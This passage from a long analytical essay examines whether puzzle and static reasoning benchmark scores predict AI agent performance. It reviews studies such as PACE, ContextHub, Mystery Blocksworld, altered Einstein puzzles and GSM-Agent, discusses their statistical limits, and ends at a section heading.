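| OSUniverse | Tasks on a computer desktop | 0.37 |
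| OSWorld | Tasks on a computer desktop | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | -0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting motion from pictures | -0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | -0.35 |

The author first described this component as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision… and also bad at math?" A colleague described it more briefly as Claude. The five models that scored highest on it were all from Anthropic, and the five that scored lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI.

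Two models with the same general capability can differ on this second component. The one that scores higher on it will tend to be better at computer and office tasks, and the other at the hardest mathematics. This is a milder version of the pattern within each generation of the invented models. A company that uses a test of self-contained reasoning to choose between two leading models could therefore pick the weaker agent.

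The evidence for the second component is weak, however, because the component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. Epoch AI also had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models, which could exaggerate how much models in the same family resemble each other. And research-level mathematics is very different from logic grids, since it requires a great deal of knowledge.

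Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one ability underlies all the tests, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce much the same correlations, but if a developer concentrated on puzzles, its agents should also improve in the deep world and not in the contingent one. The author takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

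### Predicting agent scores from 100 short questions

Most of these analyses compare whole tests, but in *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) looked for individual questions that predict agent scores, because agent tests are expensive to run. They estimate that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, costs nearly $600, while a typical planning puzzle costs less than a cent.

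They used 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The short questions came from 19 existing tests, which together supplied more than 44,000 of them. Among these tests were LogiQA (logical reading questions), PlanBench (planning puzzles) and VisualPuzzles (picture puzzles that need little knowledge). The agent scores came from a leaderboard that runs every model in the same harness. The prediction worked as follows:

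1. Set one of the 14 models aside.
2. For each short question, calculate the rank correlation between the other 13 models' results on it and their scores on the agent test.
3. Ignore whether the correlation is positive or negative, and pick questions for which it is largest.
4. Pick a second group by multiplying the size of that correlation by a measure of how much the question contributes to the main patterns in the whole table of results.
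5. Fit a formula that predicts the agent score from the 100 questions picked, and apply it to the model set aside.
6. Repeat with each of the other models set aside in turn.

A separate formula predicts which of two models will do better. The results for the four agent tests were:

| Agent test | What the agent does | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
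| GAIA | Finds answers on the web | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes bugs | 2.09 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fixes bugs reported with images | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | Writes tests that expose bugs | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | | 3.80 | 0.81 | 84% |

An important advantage of this result over the pooled correlations is that most of the 14 models came out between mid-2025 and February 2026, so it can't come from comparing GPT-2 with modern systems. Scores on short questions that don't require acting in an environment do help predict how well current models perform as agents.

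Whether an average error of 3.80 points is small depends on how much the scores vary. A natural baseline is to guess that each model will get the average score of the others. Song and colleagues don't report this baseline, but they report a similar one using lasso, a regression method that drops a question unless its contribution outweighs a penalty. At the heaviest penalty they tried, lasso probably dropped every question, which would leave only the average. Its error at that penalty was 7.49 points, about twice PACE's.

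PACE's advantage over guessing may have been smaller on SWE-bench Verified. The lasso settings, one of which probably amounts to guessing, had errors of 2.82 points or more there. Guessing was therefore at least 0.7 points worse than PACE, but the paper doesn't show exactly how much worse.

SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error in the table and also the lowest rank correlation. Both make sense if the models' scores are close together. OpenHands, the organization behind the leaderboard, reported only a small gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and several rivals on this test, but a clear gap across all five of its agent tests. In the SWE-bench run that Willison described, Opus 4.5 beat the newer Opus 4.6 by about a point. But in a June 2026 snapshot of the OpenHands leaderboard, hosted on Hugging Face, Opus 4.6's average across the five tests was six points higher than Opus 4.5's.

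Small gaps are also hard to measure. If a model solves three quarters of 500 tasks, its score has a standard error of about two percentage points, roughly the same as PACE's average error. Differences between models are somewhat more certain than this suggests, because all the models attempt the same tasks. Still, chance probably explains part of the ranking that PACE failed to predict.

Song and colleagues give no error bars for the correlations. With 14 unrelated models, a correlation of 0.67 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.9, and one of 0.89 with a true value from about 0.7 to 0.97. These ranges overlap, so it isn't clear that SWE-bench Verified is harder to predict than the others. The number of questions probably doesn't matter much, since 25 questions gave an average rank correlation of 0.83, slightly better than the 0.81 from 100.

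### What the chosen questions have in common

Picking 100 questions from more than 44,000 using 13 models can turn up chance correlations. A question unrelated to agent ability still has about a 1% chance of a rank correlation above 0.7 or below -0.7 with 13 models' agent scores. If all the questions were unrelated to agent ability, around 440 would have correlations this strong, more than four times the number picked.

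Leaving one model out of the fit guards against overfitting, because questions that match the other 13 by luck shouldn't help to predict the fourteenth. When fitted to all 14 models, lasso reproduced the SWE-bench Verified scores almost perfectly, with a correlation of 1.00, but the correlation was only 0.15 for models left out of the fit.

The safeguard has two weaknesses. First, 11 of the 14 models have a sibling from the same company in the set. When Claude Opus 4.6 is held out, for example, the formula can still be fitted to Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, so part of its success could come from answer patterns that identify a model's family. Holding out all of a company's models at once would be a stricter test. Second, Song and colleagues also used held-out models to tune settings such as the balance between the two groups of questions. If these were the same models used in the final evaluation,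 the reported scores somewhat overstate how well the formula works.

Even if the predictions are as accurate as they look, they don't show that better puzzle solvers make better agents. The method ignores the sign of a correlation when picking questions, so it can pick a question that the best agents get wrong and the weakest get right. The formula then gives that question a negative weight. This is reasonable for forecasting, but in a conventional puzzle score, which counts correct answers, such a question would favor the weakest agents.

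The questions chosen for SWE-bench Verified are particularly odd because 65 of the 100 involve images, although the agent works only with text and code. VisualWebBench, a test of understanding web pages, supplied 34, and VisualPuzzles supplied 29. Only seven came from tests of writing code. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models can already answer the coding questions, so those questions no longer distinguish between models, while the picture questions still do.

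That explanation is plausible, but the picture questions may partly separate models that can process images from models that can't, which has little to do with reasoning. Some of the 14, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder, are text models. The companies that build models that can process images may also happen to build better coding agents.

Song and colleagues labeled each source with the abilities it requires, to see which abilities each agent test depends on. For every agent test, all 100 selected questions carry the label "reasoning". This gives little support to reasoning tests, because 18 of the 19 sources have that label, including those for answering factual questions and following formatting instructions. The exception, a document retrieval test, supplies less than 1% of the pool, so 100 questions picked at random would have produced almost the same count.

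Of the sources selected most often, PlanBench and VisualPuzzles are the closest to puzzle tests. They make up about a tenth of the pool but supplied an average of 44 of the 100 selected questions, with 61 for SWT-Bench, 51 for GAIA, 36 for SWE-bench Verified and 28 for SWE-bench Multimodal. This is the best sign in the PACE results that puzzle questions can help predict agent performance. Making a case for ordinary puzzle tests would also require knowing how many of these questions had positive weights, and how well complete PlanBench and VisualPuzzles scores predict agent performance by themselves.

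Song and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the 100 questions would let a developer train a model on them and raise its predicted agent score without making it a better agent. They recommend replacing the questions regularly or keeping them private.

### Why another comparison found almost no link

In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) found only weak correlations between base models' scores on general tests and the agent performance of their finished versions. Base models have been trained on a huge amount of text but not yet taught to follow instructions and use tools. The researchers compared each base model's scores on MMLU (knowledge questions), EvalPlus (short programs) and GSM8K (school mathematics) with its finished version's score on SWE-bench Verified (coding agent tasks). Six base models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, but their finished versions' scores on SWE-bench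 Verified spanned 30 points.

The conflict with PACE is smaller than it seems. PACE took both scores from finished models, but Qin and colleagues took one score before a further stage of training and the other after it. Companies differ in how much of that stage they devote to agent work, so base models with equal knowledge can become very different agents.

The two studies also used the short questions differently. A total MMLU score counts every question equally, including those that all strong models answer correctly. If six models score within two points of each other, most of the questions no longer separate them. PACE also had MMLU in its pool, but it could leave out all of the MMLU questions or use only the few that still separated the models. A test can contain such questions even when its total score is uninformative. People who compare models normally look at the total, so the result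 from Qin and colleagues is closer to their situation. However, GSM8K is the only one of the three tests that resembles a set of puzzles.

Qin and colleagues responded by collecting records of agents and people completing tasks in software engineering and web research. They turned these records into nearly 6,000 new questions that a base model can answer without acting. In one type, the model sees a bug report and the first steps of a successful repair, and has to choose the best next step. The wrong options are steps that came later in the same repair. In another type, the model has to write the next command exactly as it appears in the record. They report that scores on these questions correlate closely with the finished models' performance as agents.

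These questions have real-world content in a static form, like the paragraph with the airline's policy, the booking and the reason for cancelling. If they predict agent performance much better than general tests do, realistic content may matter more for prediction than letting the model act. But the questions also resemble the agent tests in subject, which could explain the difference. Some come from SWE-bench Lite, which draws on the same collection of coding problems as SWE-bench Verified. A fair comparison would also need puzzles and mathematics questions of similar difficulty, so that saturation didn't put the general tests at a disadvantage.

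### How far agent tests agree with each other

How well puzzles predict agent performance also depends on which agent test is used. In *The OpenHands Index*, Michelini and Neubig describe the leaderboard's results after three months. Claude models were far ahead at writing software tests, and GPT models led at gathering information. Both did well at building large programs from scratch, while many models did well at fixing bugs in existing Python projects. Because different models led at test writing and information gathering, no single puzzle ranking could match the rankings for both.

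An average of several agent tests is a more stable target to predict, but leading models can still be too close to separate. In the June 2026 snapshot on Hugging Face, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 60.6, GPT-5.2 58.8 and GPT-5.2 Codex 58.3. A prediction that is typically off by three or four points could help a company rule out Kimi K2.5, at 49.2, but would help little in choosing among the other three.

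A better comparison would use whole puzzle tests that aren't saturated, several agent tests run in the same harness, and models released within a few months of each other. It would also need more models than PACE, which had 14 from eight companies. A study needs about 29 unrelated models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 at the usual 5% threshold, and about 85 if the true correlation is 0.3.

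## Experiments that reword or alter a puzzle

Logic puzzles and agent tasks differ in both content and form, so comparing a model's scores on them doesn't separate the two effects. Researchers can test the effect of content alone by rewording a puzzle while keeping its logic the same and still supplying all the information up front. If a model can solve a problem about islanders but not the same problem about airline tickets, its puzzle score is a poor guide to how it reasons about tickets, even when it doesn't have to look anything up.

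### The Wason selection task

Psychologists tried rewording puzzles on people before researchers tried it on AI. In the selection task, which Peter Wason devised in 1966, the solver sees four cards and a rule. In one version, the cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The solver has to choose which cards to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

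The right choice is D and 7, because a D without a 3 behind it or a 7 with a D behind it would break the rule. Turning over the 3 is pointless, because the rule allows any letter behind it. Most people correctly choose the D, but they are much more likely to choose the 3 than the 7.

Now suppose each card stands for a person in a bar, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. The cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Far more people correctly check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink, although these cards play the same logical roles as D and 7. Psychologists call this a content effect, meaning that people reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same.

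Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, wrote new card problems, some with realistic rules and some with arbitrary ones, and gave them to five language models and to human volunteers. Everyone had to pick exactly two cards, so a random guess would be right one time in six. Both people and models did better on the realistic rules, although the difference was only marginally significant for two of the models. Most volunteers did no better than chance on either kind of rule. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on a problem, beat chance on the realistic rules but not on the arbitrary ones.

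The same study tested whether people and models could spot invalid arguments, such as "All students read, and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors." People often reject this argument but accept one of the same form with a more believable conclusion, that some students write essays. All five models were also more accurate when the logical answer was the believable one. On a much easier task, comparing the sizes of things, content made no detectable difference to accuracy.

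Changing the content of a problem can easily change what the solver has to do as well. In the bar version, the solver looks for people who are breaking a rule, whereas in the letters and numbers version, the solver checks whether a rule is true. This difference may be part of the reason the bar version is easier.

### One formula in two wordings

In *Disentangling Logic*, Hua, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared abstract and real-world problems on a much larger scale, with a test called ContextHub. The test has 256 logical formulas, which a program generates at four levels of difficulty, each with more layers of inference than the one before. In the abstract version of a problem, each variable is a random string of letters. For a real-world version, Claude 3 Opus writes a sentence for each variable on one of about a dozen subjects from Wikipedia's categories, such as geography or health, then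 joins the sentences into a paragraph.

Here is one of the simplest formulas in both forms, with the geography version slightly shortened:

| Abstract version | Geography version |
|---|---|
| (vxkgr or caunc) → ybyz. Given that ybyz is false, what is the value of caunc? | If uplift or powerful erosion has shaped an area, it will have tall, steep mountains. This area has none. Can we determine whether powerful erosion has shaped it? |

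The arrow means "implies". If caunc were true, ybyz would be true too, but ybyz is false, so caunc is false. By the same reasoning, powerful erosion has not shaped the area. People miss this step when they fail to turn over the 7.

The answer to each problem is true, false or undetermined. The scores below combine accuracy on all three, and guessing would score about 33. They cover deductive problems, where the model works forward from facts to a conclusion. The real-world columns average the nine subjects for which the paper lists scores.

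| Level | Llama 3.1 8B, abstract | Llama 3.1 8B, real-world | GPT-4o, abstract | GPT-4o, real-world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3 | 84.9 | 100.0 | 82.4 |
| 2 | 51.8 | 69.6 | 98.5 | 68.3 |
| 3 | 51.5 | 55.7 | 91.7 | 53.6 |
| 4 | 45.1 | 49.0 | 83.5 | 45.6 |

Hua and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to do better on abstract problems, while small models rely more on context. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since the large model Qwen1.5 110B did about equally well on abstract and contextualized problems at level 2.

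The table also shows that GPT-4o is far ahead of Llama 3.1 8B on the abstract problems, but slightly behind it at every level when the same formulas are about real subjects. This result is more worrying for anyone who uses puzzle scores to choose a model, because on this evidence a large lead in abstract logic is almost no help in predicting which model reasons better about geography or health.

The real-world problems may be partly to blame, however. On the easiest ones, the 8-billion-parameter Llama beat GPT-4o and the 70- and 405-billion-parameter Llamas. It would be odd for a small model to be better at simple logic than all three. Human annotators checked samples and found that nearly all the problems matched their formulas, but some of the paper's examples contain mistakes. In one about an opera, the formula requires that the tenor did not forget his lines, but in the paragraph he did.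 The final answer is the same either way, but that won't always be true of such mistakes.

The wording of the questions also differs. "What is the value of caunc?" has a clear answer, but "Can we determine whether powerful erosion has shaped it?" could get a "yes", because we can determine it, or a "no", because no such erosion took place. A model might also answer "no" based on background knowledge that erosion can wear mountains down. Hua and colleagues examined 970 of GPT-4o's errors on the two easier levels and attributed a quarter to conflicts with the model's knowledge of the world and another quarter to the same type of inference as in the erosion example.

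The subject of a problem also affected scores. Problems about mathematics and philosophy were generally the hardest, and problems about people the easiest. At level 1, GPT-4o scored 67.4 on mathematics and 89.5 on technology, although the formulas came from the same set. Even a test with real-world content may therefore poorly predict how a model will do in a different field.

Hua and colleagues also trained three small Qwen models and GPT-3.5 on either 1,280 abstract problems or 1,280 real-world ones, spread evenly across the formulas. Models trained on abstract problems did well on other abstract problems but much worse on real-world ones, especially at higher levels. Models trained on real-world problems did well on both. The variety of subjects in the real-world problems doesn't seem to explain this, because GPT-3.5 often did just as well after training on a single subject.

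Training on real-world problems could have helped partly by teaching the models how to interpret questions like "Can we determine whether...?", though this wouldn't explain why it also helped with abstract problems, whose questions have a different form. The training sets included all 256 formulas, so the test problems probably had new wording but familiar logic. The experiment is therefore better evidence about transferring logic between wordings than about learning to reason in general.

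### Planning problems with disguised names

Other researchers have started with familiar content and removed it. Blocksworld is an old planning problem in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks, one block at a time. The model gets the starting position, the goal and the rules for each action, and has to write out a complete plan. PlanBench, a set of planning tests, includes a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the names of actions and relations with unrelated words. For example, picking up a block becomes "attack". Every plan that works in one version works in the other once the words are translated.

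*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested models on both versions in September 2024, using 600 problems with three to five blocks. Llama 3.1 405B solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems and 0.8% of the disguised ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It solved 37.3% when the disguise used random strings instead of misleading words and the problem description was more formal. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found a similar drop for o1-preview on problems about transporting goods, from 94% on the ordinary version to 52% on the disguised one.

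GPT-4 solved about 35% of ordinary Blocksworld problems but only 10% of those with disguised wording, even when it was given a full translation back to the ordinary terms. If the model could plan and just didn't recognize the words, the translation should have helped it do much better.

Valmeekam and colleagues write that performance on one version does not clearly predict performance on the other, but their scores suggest a closer connection. When the prompt included a worked example, the rank correlation between the two versions was about 0.71 across the nine older models scored on both. However, none of the nine solved more than 26 of the 600 disguised problems, so luck could have affected their ranking. Without a worked example, most of the nine solved no disguised problems.

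Newer models depend much less on names. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 newly generated problems from eight planning domains, including Blocksworld. These problems are much harder than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks. The researchers disguised the problems by replacing all names with random strings. They later added Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026, to the models tested.

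| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | -6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | -13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | -26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | -12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | -41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | -100% |

The best conventional planning program solved 234 problems, whether or not the names were disguised. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the ordinary problems than that program did, and nearly as many of the disguised ones.

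Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it recognized four of the eight disguised domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure. It might then have used methods it had learned for those domains. But the disguise reduced the number of problems it solved by seven in those four domains and by the same number in the other four, so recognition can't explain much of its resistance to the disguise.

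The six models in the table rank in the same order with ordinary and random names, which is unsurprising because they differ so much in age and ability. Comparing recent models is more useful. GPT-5 solved 28 fewer problems than Gemini 3 Pro with ordinary names and 51 fewer with random names, so the random names widened the gap.

The cleanest experiment of this type uses an older model, Qwen 2.5 72B. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, October 2026) tested it on the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, with an increasing share of the action and relation names replaced by meaningless ones. The model solved 67.5% with no names replaced, 62.5% with a quarter replaced, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three quarters and 40% with all of them. Forty problems are too few to read much into the small differences between neighboring steps, but the overall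 decline is clear. Renaming didn't change the length of the shortest possible plans, so longer plans can't explain the decline.

### Famous puzzles with small changes

Logic puzzles that appear all over the internet allow a more direct test of memory. *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning* (Beyer and Reed, 2025) uses two of the best known, the Einstein and Zebra puzzles. Both give clues about five houses and their owners, like the logic-grid puzzles in ZebraLogic. In one version, Beyer and Reed kept the logic of the clues but replaced some of the categories, such as drinks with hobbies. In another, they kept the categories and changed only the items, so the yellow house became azure.

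GPT-4o filled in the original Einstein grid almost perfectly. When Beyer and Reed replaced all five categories, it did little better than random guessing, which gets 20% of the cells right. Changing only the items, such as making a yellow house azure, lowered its score nearly as much. A solver that had worked out the original from its clues shouldn't do this badly after such a change, so the high score on the original probably came mostly from memory. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, kept scoring well until they had replaced more than two categories. The experiment used only 40 puzzles, with three altered versions for each type of change.

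In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) altered famous puzzles to make them easier. One of their 97 puzzles has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. When two chameleons of different colors meet, both turn into the third color. The task is to determine whether all the chameleons can end up the same color.

The chameleons can't all become the same color. Each meeting removes one chameleon from each of two colors and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two colors either stays the same or changes by three. To finish with one color, the other two must both reach zero, which is possible only if their numbers start out equal or differ by a multiple of three. The differences on the island are 2, 2 and 4, none of which is a multiple of three.

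The easy version, which Malek and colleagues call an "unpuzzle", has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Every purple chameleon can now meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon. The researchers also moved 64 of the easy problems to new settings, for example by replacing the chameleons with football fans who switch teams. The table shows the percentage of these 64 problems that each of five models solved in each version.

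| Model | Famous puzzle | Easy version | Easy version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

Four of the five models did worse on the easy version than on the famous puzzle. (o3 also did worse on the full set of 97, falling from 87.6% to 74.2%.) All of them improved when the easy problem no longer looked like the original. The models' written answers also suggest that they were relying on memory. On 31 of the 97 easy problems, GPT-4o wrongly gave almost exactly the solution to the famous puzzle, and o1 did so on 22.

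But memory of the wording may not be the only problem. Changing the setting recovered only 9 of the 27 points that o1 had lost, and o1 still failed two in five of the problems, which were supposed to be obvious. With 64 problems, each score has a standard error of about six points, so the size of the recovery is uncertain. Two of the tested models, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, also drafted the new versions and could have made some questions clearer.

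Malek and colleagues also describe GSM-Symbolic (2024), which changed the numbers in GSM8K's school mathematics problems and, separately, added irrelevant information. Both changes lowered the scores of common models. Changing the numbers doesn't change how a problem is solved, so it tests whether a model relies on the particular problem it has seen. When irrelevant information is added, the model must also decide what matters. Agents constantly have to do this, as with the gold membership in the refund example.

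The same complication affects unusual puzzle variants. Liang and colleagues built HardcoreLogic from ten types of puzzle, mixing larger puzzles, unfamiliar formats and new rules. They used regression to estimate how much each change lowered the average accuracy of open-weight models from 2025. For Sudoku, larger search spaces lowered accuracy by 39 percentage points, unusual formats such as irregular boxes by 23, and extra rules by 14. But unfamiliar formats made almost no difference to accuracy on Minesweeper.

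In one Minesweeper variant, the numbers count clusters of neighboring mines instead of single mines. The models' accuracy fell by 30 points, even though a conventional solving program has to make fewer decisions than in the standard game. Unfamiliarity may not be the only cause, because the models also had to keep track of which mines were connected, which may be hard for them even if it's easy for a solver.

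### Weak reasoning or familiar tests

One explanation for all these drops is that models can't reason independently of content. If they could, a plan for moving blocks would be just as easy to find when the blocks and actions had meaningless names. Another explanation is that the original tests partly measure familiarity, so the original scores were too high. Both can be true of the same model. GPT-4o had apparently memorized the Einstein puzzle but couldn't solve a reworded version.

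Familiarity with particular puzzles can't explain every drop in performance, because GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer of the new problems Corrêa and colleagues generated when the names changed. Ordinary names also provide useful knowledge. Anyone who reads about trucks and packages knows that a package has to be in the truck before the truck can deliver it. Using this knowledge is legitimate, and agents can use similar knowledge in real work, as GPT-4o did on the τ-bench shop tasks without a policy. Removing meaningful names gives a purer test of logic, but possibly a less realistic one. In some jobs, though, such as those that use a company's internal product codes, unfamiliar names are part of the task.

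Meaningless names can also cause mistakes that have little to do with logic. In another test, Malek and colleagues used random 20-character strings as variable names. Models often shortened the strings to single letters while reasoning, and sometimes copied them incorrectly. Errors like these could account for some of the points models lost on disguised planning problems.

On ContextHub, GPT-4o did better with meaningless strings than with real subjects, which seems to contradict the planning results. But the abstract problems are formulas in standard logical notation, a familiar format, so a test can be abstract without being unfamiliar. In the real-world versions, the model first has to find the formula in a paragraph. Rabern and colleagues tested this skill separately as symbolizing, and found that models without special training in reasoning were weak at it. Agents that work from written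 policies need the same skill.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) also provides direct evidence that models can follow rules that go against familiar patterns. The researchers described invented languages to several models without giving any examples of correct output. They designed the rules to conflict with common patterns in ordinary text, so copying those patterns would often lead to wrong answers. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. Performance varied widely and familiar patterns still had a strong influence, but a model that could only repeat such patterns shouldn't have been able to produce these results.

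Lampinen and colleagues reply to the first explanation that people show content effects too. In an earlier study, even mathematics students and academic mathematicians got less than half of the abstract selection tasks right. If failing when the content changes proved that a model can't reason, it would prove the same about mathematicians. This is a good reply to the claim that models don't reason at all, but it doesn't make puzzle scores more useful for choosing a model, just as an employer wouldn't assume that someone who solves the drinking-age problem can also solve the one with letters and numbers.

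None of these experiments required a model to act, so their results could understate or overstate how well it would do on agent tasks. Qwen failed on the renamed Blocksworld problems because it wrote actions badly and made moves that the rules didn't allow. It had to write the whole plan in advance, so a single bad move made it fail. An agent moving the blocks one at a time could have seen an error message and tried something else. But a model that reasons equally well about blocks, chameleons and airline tickets might still cancel a booking without asking the traveller for a reason.

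## Experiments that make the model find the facts for itself

A reworded puzzle still gives the model every fact at once. Other researchers keep a problem roughly the same but make the model search for the facts, ask for them, or try moves and see what happens.

### School arithmetic as a search task

*GSM-Agent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the solver has to find the total, which is 48 + 24 = 72.

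A language model turns such a problem into an agent task by splitting it into a question and separate premises, then writing a realistic document around each premise. In Natalia's case, one document might be a chat with her father about April's sales and the other a diary entry saying that she sold half as many clips in May. The agent sees only the question of how many clips Natalia sold altogether.

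Both documents go into a database with those from more than 7,000 other problems, 32,315 documents in all. The agent has two tools. One takes a search phrase and returns the five documents closest to it in meaning, and the other returns the next five. The researchers removed names from the text of 30% of the documents so that an agent couldn't find everything by searching for a name such as "Natalia".

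The experiment used only problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could solve when given the right documents, so stronger models should score close to 100% in the static form, which supplies those documents. In the interactive form, where models have to find the facts themselves, GPT-5 lost about 33 points and DeepSeek-V3 about 80.

| Model | Correct answers | Found every document | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
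| o3 | 68% | 53% | 13.3 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 52% | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 42% | 7.4 |
| Grok 4 | 53% | 42% | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 25% | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 22% | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19% | 8% | 0.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13% | 9% | 2.1 |

Each score comes from a sample of 100 tasks, so it has a standard error of up to five points. These models are all from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

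Static scores on these problems couldn't have predicted this ranking, because nearly all the models would have been tied at the top. A harder puzzle test might have predicted it better. In the LongCat report, o3 and GPT-5 were also far ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro on Sudoku-Bench, though three models are too few to prove much.

### What the lost points measure

It is tempting to read the 33 points that GPT-5 lost as the gap between reasoning and acting, but several things complicate this.

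GPT-5 found every document in only 52% of tasks but answered 67% correctly, so in at least 15% of tasks it was right without all the documents. Some of the documents it missed may have contained common knowledge, since the instructions for splitting up the problems include turning unstated knowledge into separate premises. GPT-5 may also have guessed, or remembered the original problem from GSM8K.

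Between them, the models solved only 88% of the tasks. The other 12% may just be hard, but some may be practically impossible with these tools. If the whole 12% is impossible, GPT-5 fell about 21 percentage points short of what was achievable, not 33.

Vague questions add to the difficulty. One task asks how much more Kelly paid than Becky in May 1990, without saying what they were buying. The answer depends on six documents about apples. In the recorded run, o3 searched for electricity bills, lunch payments, membership dues and a field trip. It found Kelly's apple order only after about 30 searches, when it tried "coupon". A colleague asking this question would probably have mentioned the apples, and an agent at work could have asked what the purchase was. The test's builders left out such details on purpose to make the agent explore.

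Natalia's question has a similar problem. An agent that finds the chat about April has a number it could give as the answer, and nothing in the question indicates that there were sales in May. The static version lists both months, so although the arithmetic is the same, only the agent version requires the solver to judge when it has enough information.

Zhu and colleagues also varied the search. With a database one sixteenth the size, o3's score rose from 68% to 80%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 38% to 62% and Llama 4 Scout's from 13% to 38%. The arithmetic was equally hard, so searching had caused a large part of the models' earlier drop in score. The weakest of three search engines lowered o3's score to 56% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 23%, although Zhu and colleagues describe the effect of search engine quality as marginal.

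Every model used the same simple harness, which was fair in one sense but suited some models badly. DeepSeek-R1 scored less than 1% because it expects a different format for calling tools. Claude Opus scored 4% because it often asked the user for the missing information, which is often the right thing to do on τ-bench. The researchers left both models out of their main comparison.

### Going back to earlier searches

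To find out why some models did so much better than others, Zhu and colleagues sorted the documents into 250 groups by meaning and noted which group each search came closest to. They counted a revisit whenever an agent left a group and later returned to it. Models that revisited more were more accurate. Revisits made up 25% of o3's steps but less than 1% of GPT-4o's.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it could arise just from better models searching for longer. An agent needs at least three tool calls to leave a group and come back, and GPT-4o made fewer than two on average.

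Another of their experiments casts doubt on both explanations. Whenever some models tried to stop, the researchers told them to continue. Kimi K2 went from about 5 tool calls per task to 25, and its share of revisits rose from 12% to 32%, which is higher than o3's. But its accuracy rose only from 37% to 40%. More searches and revisits don't help much if the agent can't think of a better search phrase.

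The researchers also gave several models an extra tool for revisiting, which differs from the ordinary search tool only in its name and instructions. With this tool, Qwen3-235B's accuracy rose from 19% to 46% and Kimi K2's from 37% to 46%. But an extra tool for "exploring", which is also the search tool under another name, raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy to 42%, and telling Kimi K2 to think more helped it as much as the revisit tool did. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from 20% to 11% with the revisit tool, probably because it mostly stopped writing its answers in the required format.

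The gains therefore probably come from encouraging more careful work in general, not from revisiting. Relabeling an existing tool raised Qwen3's score from well below Gemini 2.5 Pro's original score to above it. An evaluator ranking models as agents has to decide how much such help to give each one, which is also a problem with ARC Prize's interactive games.

### Knowing what to ask

A model can also get missing facts by asking questions instead of searching a database. *From Passive to Active Reasoning* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compared problems that supply all the facts with problems in which the model has to ask for them. But Zhu and colleagues point out that the study used different tasks for the two conditions, so the tasks might have differed in difficulty.

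In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) tested whether models could pick the right question to ask, separately from whether they could solve the problem. They removed one necessary fact from each problem and had models choose, from a list, the question that would recover it. The best models did well on school arithmetic but picked the right question only 40–50% of the time on logic and planning problems. The models sometimes chose the wrong question even for problems they could solve when given all the facts.

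This design has no search engine to affect the results and no long conversation in which errors can build up, so it is better evidence than GSM-Agent that knowing what to ask is partly separate from knowing how to reason from the answer. It also suggests that arithmetic is an easy case, because the missing number in a sum is usually obvious. In a logic problem, the solver may have to work through several possibilities to see which fact would determine the answer.

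### Grid puzzles with a move checker

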